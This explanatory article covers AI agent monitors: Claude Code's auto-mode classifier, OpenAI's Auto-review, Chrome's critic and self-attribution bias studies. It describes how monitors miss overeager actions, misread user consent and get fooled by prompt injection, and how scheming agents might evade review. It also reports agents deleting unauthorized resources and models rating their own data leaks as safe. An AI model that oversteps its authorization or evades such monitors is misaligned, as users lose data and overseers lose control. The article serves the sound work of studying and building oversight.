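# Using a second language model to monitor an AI agent: isolated context and reliance on a single judge

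## What does it mean for one language model to watch another from outside?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by repeatedly choosing actions, such as running a command or filling in a web form, and reading the results. Some of those actions delete files, spend money or send private data elsewhere, and a person who has to approve each one soon stops reading closely. Developers have therefore begun to add monitors, which are second language model calls that judge the agent's behaviour and do none of its task. A monitor can log a verdict, warn the agent, block an action or stop the run. In an older practice, LLM-as-judge, a language model grades or compares outputs, usually finished ones, whereas a monitor judges how the agent acts, often while it is still working.

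### A request to clean up old branches

*How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering article about Anthropic's coding agent, describes a case that shows the parts of such a system. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a named line of work in a code repository, stored locally on the user's machine or remotely on a server shared with colleagues. The agent listed the remote branches, built a pattern to match some of them, and issued a command to delete the matches. The user may have meant only the local branches.

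The agent worked in an action loop, in which it read its context, chose an action, received the result, and began again. Context is the text a model has when it produces an answer. At the start of this run, the context would have held the agent's standing instructions and the user's short message. After one action, it also held a list of remote branches. In most agents, it would then have included any notes the model wrote to itself about which branches counted as old. The trajectory is the full record of a run, including the user's messages, the agent's text, its actions and their results.

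Before deleting anything, the agent could have asked itself whether the user meant the remote branches. It would have answered in the same context, which still contained its plan and the reading of the request that produced it. With a monitor, the software around the agent instead makes a new call to a language model, gives it some account of the run (here, perhaps, the user's request and the deletion command), and asks whether the request covers the command.

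### How far outside?

"Outside" can mean another conversation, other instructions, another process or another model, and real systems mix these freely.

Most commonly, "outside" means that the monitor runs in a separate conversation from the agent. Anthropic's *Define outcomes*, the documentation for a feature in which an agent works towards a written standard, describes a grader with its own context window (the text a model can process at once). The stated purpose is to keep the main agent's implementation choices from influencing the grade. The grader's instructions also differ from the agent's, because its task is to check the work against a rubric rather than produce it.

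Running a monitor as a separate process does little by itself to make it an outside observer. Claude Code, for example, can start what Anthropic calls a fork, a copy of the agent that runs in the background and inherits the parent's system prompt, tools, model and entire message history. A fork that checked its parent's work would be outside the parent only in the sense that it ran as a separate process.

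*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a browsing agent in Google's Chrome whose main model reads web pages. A malicious page can contain text written to hijack that model, an attack known as indirect prompt injection. Chrome therefore passes each proposed action to a separate model, the User Alignment Critic, which receives only metadata about the action and none of the unfiltered web content. Both models come from Google's Gemini family, so they may make some of the same errors.

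Chrome's critic is an example of context isolation, which means giving the monitor a fresh context that leaves out chosen parts of the agent's trajectory. The omission matters because a developer could paste the whole trajectory into a fresh conversation, and the monitor would then be exposed to every planted instruction and persuasive excuse that the agent had read or written. The drawback of isolation is that the monitor has less information, and Parker acknowledges that the critic has less context but a simpler job. In the branch case, a monitor that saw only the user's request and the deletion pattern couldn't tell which branches the pattern would match.

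### Before, during or after the action

A monitor that acts as a gate must approve an action before it runs, so a command to delete remote branches would wait for a verdict. Chrome's critic and the check in Claude Code's auto mode are both gates. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on several paid plans in August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. A parallel observer runs alongside the agent without approving each action. It might notice the agent listing remote branches and send a warning, but if the warning is too slow, the agent will already have deleted them.

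Review afterwards starts when the run is over. OpenAI uses it for the coding agents that its own staff run. SecurityBrief New Zealand, a trade news site, reports that a monitor examines each session within 30 minutes of its end and sends suspicious cases to people. This can't prevent an agent from deleting many branches, although a colleague may still have a copy to restore half an hour later. Some reviews fall between "after" and "during" a run. The grader described in Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* judges work that the agent has already produced and points out what needs to change, and the agent then tries again.

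The timing of a monitor's verdict determines what it can still affect, and the return channel, the route by which the verdict reaches the agent or a person, determines how much force it has. A log entry is the weakest channel. A message adds text to the agent's context, which the agent may or may not act on. A refusal stops one action, and a cancellation stops the run. A monitor can also call in a human. Designers combine these channels. In Claude Code's auto mode, the agent receives a refusal as the result of the action it tried, with an instruction to find a safer path. After three refusals in a row or twenty in total, the software stops the model and turns to the user. If no user is present, it ends the process.

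Suppose the monitor is wrong, and the user did want those remote branches deleted. Logging the mistaken verdict wastes a minute of a reviewer's time. Refusing the action makes the agent try again, which is why Anthropic regards such errors as survivable. Cancelling the run loses everything the agent had done so far, and the chance of this grows quickly over a long run. If a monitor wrongly objects to one harmless action in 200, and its errors are independent, a run of 200 harmless actions has a 63% chance of drawing at least one objection (1 − 0.995²⁰⁰). The user may never notice if the agent can retry after each objection, but if each one cancels the run, most runs of that length fail.

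When a gate makes the opposite mistake and approves a harmful deletion, the deletion runs, no matter how forceful a refusal would have been. Sending repeated refusals to a human doesn't help either, because an approved action never reaches the human.

A design has a single point of judgment when one model's verdict alone decides whether and how the agent proceeds. The phrase is not an established technical term. It is based on "single point of failure", the engineering term for a component whose breakdown stops the whole system. The analogy is imperfect because a breakdown is usually obvious, whereas a mistaken approval looks exactly like a sound one.

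### Counting the errors

A monitor makes a miss, or false negative, when it lets a harmful action through, and a false alarm, or false positive, when it blocks or flags a harmless one. In a hypothetical case, an agent performs 10,000 actions, 100 of them harmful, and the monitor flags 80 of the harmful actions and 99 of the harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 | 20 (misses) | 100 |
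| Harmless | 99 (false alarms) | 9,801 | 9,900 |
| Total | 179 | 9,821 | 10,000 |

The base rate, the share of all actions that are harmful, is 1%. Recall is the share of harmful actions that are flagged, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged actions that are harmful, here 80 out of 179, or about 45%. Developers often report two other rates. Anthropic gives the false-negative rate, the share of harmful actions that get through (20% in the table, and always 100% minus recall), and the false-positive rate, the share of harmless actions that are blocked (99 out of 9,900, or 1%).

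A false-positive rate of 1% sounds close to harmless, yet more than half of this monitor's flags are wrong. The base rate is responsible. With recall *r*, false-positive rate *f* and base rate *b*,

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

If the base rate falls to one harmful action in 1,000 and the monitor stays the same, then in 10,000 actions it catches 8 of the 10 harmful ones and raises about 100 false alarms, so precision falls to roughly 7%. Someone who reads the flags by hand would notice that drop immediately, but it would hardly affect an agent whose actions must pass the monitor as a gate, because the gate would still refuse 1% of its harmless actions.

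To calculate any of these figures, somebody has to know which actions were harmful. In the branch case, whether the command was harmful depends on what the user intended, so refusing the same command for the same reason could be either a catch or a false alarm.

### An early overseer

Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, built an agent that rewrites its own source code to do better on programming tests. A main agent delegates work to sub-agents, and one round of self-improvement can last about an hour, long enough for a sub-agent to wander off the task or repeat a failing step. To catch this, they added an "asynchronous overseer", a language model that runs in a concurrent thread, every 30 seconds by default and on key events, and can cancel an agent's work.

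The overseer reads a tree of which agent called which, along with each agent's stream of messages, tool calls and results, with the long parts cut. Because it sees all the agents, it can spot a sub-agent redoing work that another has finished. In the sample traces that Robeyns and colleagues print, a message is cut to its first fifty characters or so, and a shell command is reduced to the name of the tool, the time it took and the word "Success". An overseer could recognise a loop from such a trace, but it couldn't distinguish a deletion of remote branches from any other successful command.

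The overseer is prompted to decide whether it has enough information for a confident assessment, whether the agents are making healthy progress, and whether any of them needs steering. The prompt also notes that some agents legitimately take a long time. The overseer responds by filling in fixed fields for whether the agent is progressing, whether it is looping, which agent should receive a message and what it should say, whether the software should cancel an agent, when the next check should happen, and notes for the overseer's next call. The software places any message in the running agent's context, among its own reasoning and tool results.

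Before cancelling a sub-agent, the overseer must have sent at least one message. It must also explain the cancellation to the parent agent, and it should cancel sparingly because a replacement often has to start from scratch. In the paper's sample verdict, a software-developer sub-agent is stuck in a loop trying to install a program, and an earlier warning has not helped. The overseer cancels it and suggests that the parent start another with clearer instructions. These rules reduce the reliance on a single judge but don't remove it, because the same model issues the warning and decides whether it has failed.

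A check every 30 seconds suits failures that unfold over minutes. Each test problem had a 300-second limit, which allows about ten scheduled checks. Many of the commands in the printed traces finish in less than a tenth of a second, so the overseer would normally detect a bad deletion only after it was done.

The overseer is also not fully independent of the agent. Robeyns and colleagues note that it can use a different model from the agent it watches, and they count this among their safety measures. But they also left the oversight mechanisms open to self-improvement along with the rest of the code, so the agent may rewrite the overseer even though the overseer runs outside its conversation. The paper gives test scores for the whole system, but it doesn't report how often the overseer's interventions were right or include a comparison run without the overseer.

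### The observer in Claude Code

In July 2026, a more restrained design appeared in Claude Code, unannounced by Anthropic. *Claude Code Observer Agents* describes it, based on an inspection of versions 2.1.207 to 2.1.209 by Claude Fast, a company that sells add-ons for the product. The feature was experimental, and Anthropic could switch it off remotely. Inspecting the software can show what it contains, but not how well the observer works or how many people use it.

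Claude Code pairs one working agent with one observer. After each of the agent's turns, the observer receives a digest of user messages, tool calls, tool results and a note that the turn has ended. Unlike the 2025 overseer, it doesn't receive the agent's own commentary. The software cuts each entry in the digest at 2,000 characters. The observer can send a short report if it sees a mistake about to compound or a constraint the agent has missed. Otherwise, its instructions are to stay silent, which is what it is expected to do on most turns. It can't block, pause or cancel anything, and a report that arrives after the agent has finished is lost.

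Each digest comes with a statement that its contents are "data, not instructions to you", because tool results can contain planted text, and an observer that obeyed it would be following an attacker's instructions. This is weaker protection than Chrome's, because Chrome withholds the web content from its critic, while Claude Code shows the observer tool results and relies on the model to treat them as evidence.

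The observer's reports to the agent are also labeled as advisory, as not coming from the user, and as never counting as the user's consent, so they are no reason to loosen permission settings. The agent can read a report and carry on, whether it is mistaken or correct, so the observer isn't a single point of judgment. As of late November 2026, Anthropic's official documentation of subagents still did not mention observers, but it had a similar rule that, for the agents it did cover, a message from another agent does not count as the user's approval of a pending permission request.

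## How do monitors in use today decide what an agent may do?

The observer in Claude Code can only advise, but two other monitors for coding agents can refuse an action. Their makers have published enough detail to follow a decision from start to finish. Anthropic released auto mode for Claude Code in March 2026, and OpenAI released Auto-review for its coding agent, Codex, in April. Both companies had noticed that people approve almost every request. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts.

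### What reaches auto mode's classifier

Auto mode's monitor, which Anthropic calls a classifier, is an ordinary language model with a long prompt. The model was Claude Sonnet 4.6 at launch, and by late November 2026 the default was Sonnet 5. Anthropic tuned the monitor mainly to catch overeager behavior and honest mistakes. An overeager agent understands the goal but goes further than the user would allow, for instance by searching for other people's credentials after a login fails. An honest mistake might be taking a shared resource for a test copy.

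The classifier reviews only part of what the agent does. Under the March design, the agent could read files, search text and keep a to-do list without review, because none of these actions changes anything. It could also edit files inside the project folder without review, because version control lets a developer see and undo the edits. The classifier reviewed shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), web requests, calls to outside services, subagent launches and edits outside the project.

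Users can also approve certain commands in advance, and those rules apply before the classifier checks anything. Anthropic found that by June 2026 nearly half of active command-line users had written such a rule for shell commands, and many of the rules were broad enough to let the agent run almost any program. Auto mode suspends the broad rules while it is on. Narrow rules still apply, so a developer who has pre-approved the project's test command doesn't have to wait for the classifier when the agent runs it. Anthropic warns in its configuration guide that a narrow rule can also allow a destructive variant of a command, and describes a setting that sends nearly every shell command to the classifier, which adds a delay each time.

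The current version makes finer distinctions. According to Anthropic's documentation from late November, edits to some sensitive files, including Claude Code's own settings, go to the classifier even when a user's rule would allow them. The first time the agent tries to read a file outside its working folders, Claude Code prompts the user. Commands that Claude Code recognizes as deleting something like the user's whole home directory normally bypass the classifier. In a terminal, the user has two minutes to approve such a command before Claude Code refuses it.

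### A quick verdict, then a considered one

The classifier checks each action it receives in up to two stages. In the first, the prompt instructs the model to "err on the side of blocking" and to answer yes (block) or no (allow) without reasoning, so the check is fast and takes little compute. If the answer is no, the action runs. If it is yes, the model reads the same material again with only the final instruction changed, and reasons before answering. The classifier blocks the action only if the second answer is also yes.

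The monitor therefore refuses an action only if both stages vote to refuse it. The second stage can remove false alarms and add misses, but it cannot add false alarms or catch actions that the first stage missed. Anthropic's error rates show how many false alarms it removes and how many misses it adds.

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Overeager actions missed (52 real actions) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic attempts) |
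|---|---|---|---|
| Fast stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The 10,000 actions came from Anthropic employees' ordinary use of Claude Code. The fast stage alone would have blocked about 850 of them, and the reasoning stage cuts this to about 40. But the reasoning stage also lets through roughly 11% of the overeager actions that the fast stage had caught, and 4% of the data leaks.

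Anthropic calls the 17% miss rate "the honest number". It matters most to a user because it comes from real actions by an agent trying to help, but it is also the least certain figure. It represents nine missed actions out of 52, a sample so small that the true rate could be anywhere between about 9% and 30%. The sample also leaves out any overeager action that nobody noticed, because Anthropic drew it from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards.

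Anthropic reports that at Gusto, a payroll company, about 10% of sessions since mid-May included a refusal, and presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful. False alarms alone could produce that figure. If the classifier wrongly refused 0.4% of harmless actions, and its errors were independent, a session of 26 harmless actions would have about a 10% chance of at least one refusal. Someone would have to check how many of the refusals were right to know how useful the classifier is.

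### Rules, exceptions and consent

The classifier's prompt has a fixed part and three slots that users and organizations can edit. One slot lists the code repositories, internet domains and storage the organization trusts. The other two hold the block rules and the exceptions to them. The classifier compares the action with the block rules, looks for an exception, considers what the user authorized, and then decides whether to block the action.

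In March the classifier had more than twenty block rules. They covered destroying or leaking data, weakening security (by switching off logs, for example, or editing the agent's own permissions), trusting things the agent had no reason to trust, such as code copied from a stranger's repository, and skipping review on shared systems. The exceptions were narrow, such as installing software packages that the project already listed. Under its prompt, the classifier must also judge effects over wording, so if the agent writes and runs a script, the classifier must work out what the script does.

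The list has since grown much longer and more specific. Anthropic's classifier now blocks the agent from merging a pull request (a proposed change to shared code) that no human has approved, and from disabling a test that guards a security feature. One rule has loosened. The March rules blocked pushes straight to a project's main branch, but the current rules allow them in the repository where the agent is working, as long as the content passes the other checks.

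Many of these rules allow an otherwise blocked action if the user has asked for it, so the classifier has to judge whether the user consented. Under Anthropic's rules, it starts by treating whatever the agent chose on its own as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. One user told an agent "cancel my job". The agent looked through a shared computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The user had asked for a cancellation but had never identified that job, which could have been a colleague's, so the classifier should block the deletion.

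Anthropic examined the classifier's misses and found that in most of them the classifier had correctly identified the danger, such as a deletion or a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of a branch. But it had wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. A user might have said "clean up the PR", which doesn't mention force-pushing, or might have approved one similar action earlier in the session. The classifier found something that resembled approval and didn't check whether it covered the damage the action could do. Anthropic tried rewording the prompt to correct the error, but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

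Longer block lists do much less for a classifier that recognizes a dangerous command and then produces a justification for allowing it than they would for one that failed to recognize the danger. Many of these justifications may come from the reasoning stage, since misses on overeager actions rise from 6.6% to 17% there, but Anthropic doesn't break its finding down by stage.

Anthropic now requires a user who consents to a dangerous action to name both the action and the specific thing that makes it dangerous. "You can force-push" is not sufficient because it does not specify a branch. An approval covers one action unless the user grants it as standing permission. Some rules, which Anthropic calls hard denies, now apply even if the user consents. The built-in one forbids sending data outside the trusted environment. A user who wants to do that anyway must leave auto mode or run the command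 personally.

Prohibitions work in a similar way. If the user says "don't push", the classifier blocks pushes until the user lifts the ban, even if the agent judges that some condition for lifting it has been met. But the classifier rereads the ban from the conversation at every check. If the software shortens a long conversation and drops that message, the ban may be lost, so Anthropic recommends a fixed rule to anyone who needs a guarantee.

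Outside testing gives some evidence that the classifier has improved. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions and shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic. Anthropic then gave the classifier more information, such as whether a repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work. Anthropic reports that the miss rate across Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic never saw, the updated classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. These attacks are more malicious than anything in the sample of 52 overeager actions, so the improvement doesn't show that the 17% miss rate on that sample has fallen. The fix also may not help when the classifier misreads consent, because it mostly supplied missing facts, and in those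 cases the classifier usually has the relevant facts already.

### Work handed to subagents

User consent is harder to determine when an agent delegates a task to a subagent. In the subagent's conversation, the main agent's instruction appears where the user's message would normally be, so whatever the main agent ordered looks authorized. The classifier therefore reviews the task before the subagent starts, while the task is still recognizable as the main agent's own choice, and can block the delegation. While the subagent works, its actions go through the same checks as the main agent's.

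The classifier runs again when the subagent finishes and reviews everything it did, because a subagent given a harmless task can still be hijacked by instructions planted in a web page it reads. If the classifier flags a problem, the subagent's actions have already run, and Anthropic's software still delivers its report, with a security warning at the top. According to Anthropic, the current version also reviews messages between agents before delivering them.

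### After a refusal

When auto mode refuses an action, it gives the agent a reason, which in most sessions is now just the name of the matching rule. Auto mode pauses after three refusals in a row or twenty in total, and resumes once the user approves the action in question.

If false alarms occurred at random, at a rate of 0.4%, the chance of the classifier refusing three particular harmless actions in a row would be less than one in ten million. A run of refusals more likely means that the agent is persisting with something it shouldn't do, or that the classifier lacks some fact about the user's systems and keeps making the same mistake. Anthropic considers the second explanation the usual one.

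In unattended runs, Claude Code now responds to reaching the limit by refusing the action and letting the agent keep working, so a misinformed classifier no longer ends a long overnight job. But Anthropic had described the limit as the backstop against an agent that repeatedly pushes towards an outcome the user wouldn't want, and it no longer stops such an agent in unattended runs. If there is no verdict because a check fails or returns an unreadable answer, Claude Code blocks the action.

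### Auto-review and the edge of the sandbox

OpenAI built its approval check around a sandbox, a set of limits that software enforces on a program regardless of what the program attempts. In its default mode, Codex can read files, edit those in designated folders and run local commands, but it can't use the network. The agent has to ask before it crosses any of these limits. A person used to answer these requests, but a separate Codex agent now does, as Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*. They argue that the main agent is trained to finish the user's task and may treat an approval as one more obstacle, while the reviewer only has to decide whether one action should run.

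At launch the reviewer was GPT-5.4 Thinking, set to a low level of reasoning. According to OpenAI's documentation, *Auto-review*, it reads a condensed transcript and the exact request. The transcript leaves out the agent's hidden reasoning but includes relevant results of earlier actions. Anthropic withholds such results from its own classifier so that text planted in them can't reach it. OpenAI's reviewer can also run read-only checks to look things up, though it rarely does.

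Like auto mode, OpenAI's reviewer considers whether the user has consented to an action. Internally, OpenAI (2026) has it approve low-risk actions, and high-risk ones if the user has given sufficient authorization. The reviewer might therefore make the same mistake as Anthropic's classifier, but OpenAI hasn't published a comparable analysis of why its reviewer misses overeager actions.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the system with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stay inside the sandbox and get no review. The reviewer approves 713 of the remaining 720 and refuses seven. The agent finds a safer way to continue after four of the refusals, and stops to ask the user after the other three. The reviewer therefore reduces the number of requests a person would face from 720 to three. Trębacz and colleagues note that the proportions vary with the task and the sandbox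 settings.

They also measured how often the reviewer agreed with people. It approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that OpenAI staff had approved in March 2026. If the staff were right, its false-alarm rate is roughly 0.9%. At that rate, it would refuse six or seven of 720 requests even if none were harmful, which is about as many as the seven refusals in the illustration. Most of those seven may therefore be false alarms, or cases in which staff had approved something they shouldn't have.

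Harmful actions are rare in OpenAI's own traffic, so Trębacz and colleagues used synthetic cases to test how often the reviewer missed them. The reviewer refused 90.3% of overeager actions, a category covering unintended data transfers, weakened security and irreversible operations. It refused 99.3% of the actions in a set of prompt-injection cases involving remote code execution, stolen secrets and uploads to outside servers. Across all the injection categories, including destructive deletions and data tampering, recall fell to 90.2%. The researchers say the reviewer allowed most of the additional cases because it considered them not serious enough, and that researchers often agreed. Recall in such a test depends heavily on what its designers count as harmful.

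When the reviewer refuses an action, Codex receives an explanation and an instruction not to pursue the same result by a workaround. In OpenAI's internal use, Codex recovers from more than half of refusals by finding an acceptable alternative. OpenAI says Codex aborts the turn after three refusals in a row, or ten within the last fifty reviews. A user can overrule a refusal, but only for that exact action and for one retry. The retry goes back to the reviewer with the user's approval, and the reviewer can still refuse it if policy doesn't let users override that kind of refusal.

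An agent's response to a refusal depends partly on its training. *Path to Astra* (2026) describes test runs that OpenAI started immediately after an Auto-review refusal to see what its Astra model would do next. Astra failed if it retried a similar command or exploited a configuration flaw to avoid review. It never attempted to get around Auto-review.

### What Auto-review does not protect against

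Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating the system as a guarantee of security. In tests, people and automated attackers found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands. OpenAI was working on fixes, but the team doesn't expect systems of this kind ever to provide certainty.

They also rule it out as a defense against scheming, in which a model strategically hides its intentions. A scheming agent could write a request that looks harmless, or do its damage inside the sandbox, which the reviewer does not monitor. For these risks they recommend additional monitors, including ones that read the agent's reasoning. In September, OpenAI announced that it would deploy such monitors with Astra. They examine the model's reasoning as well as its actions and can stop a task automatically. In ChatGPT and Codex, the user may be asked to review the action before the task continues.

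### Two gates in different places

Suppose an agent is about to run a command that deletes a project folder containing the only copy of some old experimental results. Codex's default sandbox lets the agent change files in the project, so the command runs without review. Claude Code would normally send the command to the classifier, which has a rule against irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session. Codex has the advantage when a verdict is wrong, because its sandbox still restricts everything the reviewer hasn't approved. Claude Code also offers a sandbox for shell commands, but users can run the sandbox and auto mode independently.

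The companies also treat broad permissions differently. Auto mode suspends them, whereas OpenAI advises users to write narrower rules, because broad ones often remove the boundary that Auto-review is supposed to guard. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's staff had pre-approved every command beginning with "python".

Far more people now use Anthropic's gate by default. Anthropic changed the default in August after a study in which auto mode caught far more planted commands than paid testers did. On October 22, it announced that auto mode would also become the default in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans the following week. By late November, interactive terminal sessions started in auto mode on every plan. OpenAI has been more cautious. *权限*, a Chinese-language version of its permissions page from September, recommends that people approve requests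 themselves for most tasks. In the desktop app, users have to enable Auto-review in the settings and then select it.

The two systems cannot be ranked by their published numbers. OpenAI's auto-review catches 90.3% of overeager actions and Anthropic's auto mode catches 83%, but OpenAI wrote its cases for the test, while Anthropic collected its cases from real sessions, and there is no way to tell which set is harder. Auto-review refuses 0.07% of all actions, while auto mode blocks 0.4% of harmless ones. Auto-review's rate is low mainly because the sandbox lets 93% of actions run without review. The reviewer refuses 0.9% of the requests that it sees and that staff had approved.

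The two companies also count misses differently. A harmful command that runs inside Codex's sandbox never reaches the reviewer, so it doesn't lower Auto-review's recall, even though it still harms the user. A fair comparison would give both products the same tasks and count every harmful action that ran, whether or not a monitor reviewed it.

In July 2026, Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator, to run 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each against three Claude models in auto mode and GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. No attack succeeded against the Claude models, and 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol. These results are weak evidence about the two gates. Even with auto mode off and no other safeguards, attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so the classifier had almost nothing to catch. Without Auto-review, attacks on GPT-5.6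 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time, so OpenAI's gate was associated with a drop of about two-thirds. OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results.

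## Why not ask the agent to check itself in the same conversation?

Auto mode and Auto-review both get their verdicts from a separate model call. A developer could avoid that call by asking the agent itself. In the branch example, the software would hold the deletion and add a message to the agent's conversation asking whether the user's request covered the remote branches.

### The case for a follow-up question

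Asking the agent a follow-up question is easy to implement. The developer doesn't have to maintain a second set of instructions or decide which parts of the record to give a monitor, because the agent already has the whole record, including the list of branches that its pattern matched.

Asking the agent in the same conversation also takes little computation. When a language model reads a conversation, it computes intermediate values for each token (a word or part of a word), and the software can store these values in a KV cache. If the conversation runs to 50,000 tokens and the question adds 100, the model processes the 100 new tokens and reuses the stored values for the rest. A separate monitor starts from different instructions, so it can't reuse the agent's values. Even an isolated monitor that read only 5,000 tokens would have fifty times as much new text to process.

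Some developers still build agents this way. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) describes a coding agent that submits a patch (a proposed change to the code) and is then prompted to act as a "hostile, meticulous reviewer" of its own work. The software can repeat this audit up to three times. Its instructions are to work out the correct result from the bug report before looking again at its patch's output, because a reviewer who starts from the output can easily mistake it for the right answer.

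Huang and colleagues found in 2024 that models couldn't reliably correct their own reasoning without outside feedback. Song (2026) cites this finding in *Cross-Context Review* as a reason to review work in a fresh session. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) reported that models often miss an error in their own output but correct the identical error when it comes from outside. The average "blind spot" was 64.5%, and appending the word "Wait" reduced it by 89.3%. According to *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026), this reduction suggests that the models had the ability to find these errors but weren't using it.

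### One action in three conversations

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested how a model's judgment of an action changes when the action appears to be its own. They kept the action the same and changed where it appeared in the conversation.

In the baseline, the user presents an action in a new conversation and asks the model to rate it, which puts the model in roughly the position of a separate monitor. In the previous-turn format, the action appears in the conversation as the model's own earlier turn, and the user then asks for a rating, as in the follow-up question about the branches. In the same-turn format, the user asks for both the action and the rating, and the model gives them in one response.

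Khullar and colleagues define self-attribution bias as a model's tendency to rate an action as more correct or less risky when the conversation implies that the action is its own. They report testing ten Claude, GPT, Gemini and Gemma models but list eleven, the newest of which was released in August 2025.

One set of tasks concerned code correctness. The models wrote patches for real software bugs, and the researchers ran each project's tests to see which patches worked. They chose bugs that a weaker model had failed to fix, so there would be plenty of plausible mistakes to judge.

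To test code risk, the researchers planted comments in the code to steer the models toward insecure patches. They kept only patches where a model had followed the comments, then asked for a risk rating and a decision on whether to approve the patch. The computer-use tasks included 200 written scenarios, half of them about phishing or scam emails, and a simulation in which an assistant with email tools could leak confidential documents.

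### How much the ratings changed

In the code-correctness task, the models' ratings separated working patches from broken ones almost perfectly in a fresh context. Khullar and colleagues measured this with AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen broken one, with a tie counting as half. A perfect judge scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

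| Where the patch appeared | AUROC | Pairs in the wrong order, per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh context | 0.99 | 1 |
| The model's previous turn | 0.92 | 8 |
| The same turn as the rating | 0.89 | 11 |

AUROC depends only on the order of the ratings. If a model had added two points to its rating of every patch it wrote, AUROC would have stayed at 0.99, and a developer could have compensated by raising the pass mark. But the models raised their ratings of broken patches more than their ratings of working ones, so some broken patches ended up rated above working ones, and moving the pass mark can't correct that order.

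These figures describe one model, and Khullar and colleagues are inconsistent about which one. In a figure caption, GPT-5 rates its own code and Claude Sonnet 4 is the outside rater, but in their discussion of the same results, Sonnet 4 is the monitor throughout. Either way, the three numbers in the table are not an average across ten models.

The change was larger in one of the code-risk settings, where a monitor was five times as likely to approve a patch that followed a planted instruction. Khullar and colleagues don't attribute this figure to a particular model. The most extreme changes came from the email simulation, where Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a real leak of confidential documents at 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh context, and at 0 in the conversation where the leak had happened. With those ratings, a gate that blocked anything above 5 would have stopped the leak only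 if the monitor ran in a fresh context.

Such reversals were rare, but five to ten times as common as reversals in the opposite direction. *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer*, an earlier version of the research, gives a milder example. After the researchers forced models to click a phishing link, the models rated the click 20% less risky than when they judged it in isolation.

Every model showed the bias in at least some tasks. Waiting a turn before asking for the rating helped a little with code correctness, but it was not a reliable fix, because the models were especially likely to approve insecure patches in that format.

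More reasoning didn't reliably help either. Khullar and colleagues varied how much hidden reasoning Claude Sonnet 4 could do before rating the risk of code, and found no consistent effect on the bias. Longer reasoning weakened the bias in some cases, they suggest, because it made the conversation less like one the model would have produced itself.

### Telling the model who wrote the action

Khullar and colleagues showed models the same insecure patches in a fresh context and told them that they had written the patches, that another model had, or nothing about the author. Each model's average risk ratings typically stayed within half a point of each other on a ten-point scale. Perceived risk dropped sharply only when the patch appeared as the model's own earlier output. This suggests that the bias doesn't come from a model's loyalty to work it knows to be its own, because a label should then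 have been enough to produce it. They varied the labels only in fresh contexts, so an agent might still judge its work more strictly if someone told it, mid-conversation, that a stranger had written it.

Labels do have some effect on newer models. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, to rate sets of story ingredients. Each set was chosen from the same list of 200 sentences, so writing style could not reveal which model had chosen it. The models rated a set 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale when it was labeled "your own selection" than when the label credited "another language model". The set's true origin made no detectable difference.

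Chae and colleagues present this as clear evidence of bias, while Khullar and colleagues describe the effect of labels as very weak, but the shifts they report are similar in size. A shift of 0.43 covers about 7% of a scale from 1 to 7, and half a point covers 5% of a scale from 0 to 10. Shifts this small would change a gate's decision only when an action's score was already close to the threshold, whereas a fall from 9 to 0 would get almost any action through.

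Anthropic describes a related test in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's testing. Graders scored records of agents at work, some of which included unacceptable behavior such as an agent escalating its own permissions. Anthropic told the graders that either Claude or another company's model had produced each record, but a different, weaker model had produced them all. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 favored the supposed Claude records by less than 0.2 points out of ten, while Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 showed more favoritism. Anthropic chose this design so that a grader's ability to recognize its own work wouldn't affect the results. The test therefore can't detect the larger effect that Khullar and colleagues found.

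### Why fixed examples hide the bias

Developers often test a monitor on a fixed set of examples, because people can label the examples once and reuse them for every new version. The examples usually come from another model or from people. Researchers call such material off-policy, and they call material generated by the model under test on-policy.

Khullar and colleagues inserted off-policy patches into both self-judging formats, as though the monitor had written them, and the AUROC was 0.99 in each. A developer who relied on that test would conclude that a follow-up question works as well as a separate monitor. In use, the agent would be judging its own patches, and the AUROC would be 0.92 or 0.89. A pass mark chosen using the off-policy patches would let through more broken patches than the developer expected.

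If the figure caption is right, the comparison between 0.99 and 0.89 involves different raters as well as different kinds of patch. Stronger evidence comes from a larger set of tests in which models rated each other's work. Ratings rose most when a model judged its own patch in a self-judging format, and much less when it judged another model's patch. The computer-use scenarios were an exception, because models rated actions as less risky when the actions appeared to be their own, even though the researchers had written them all in advance.

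Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, offer a possible mechanism. They measured how uncertain models were about each next token before and after post-training, the stage that turns a general text predictor into an assistant. After post-training, Llama 3.1 70B was less uncertain when reading its own text than when reading text by other models. The model showed no such difference before post-training. The difference was greatest when the text appeared in the assistant's turn.

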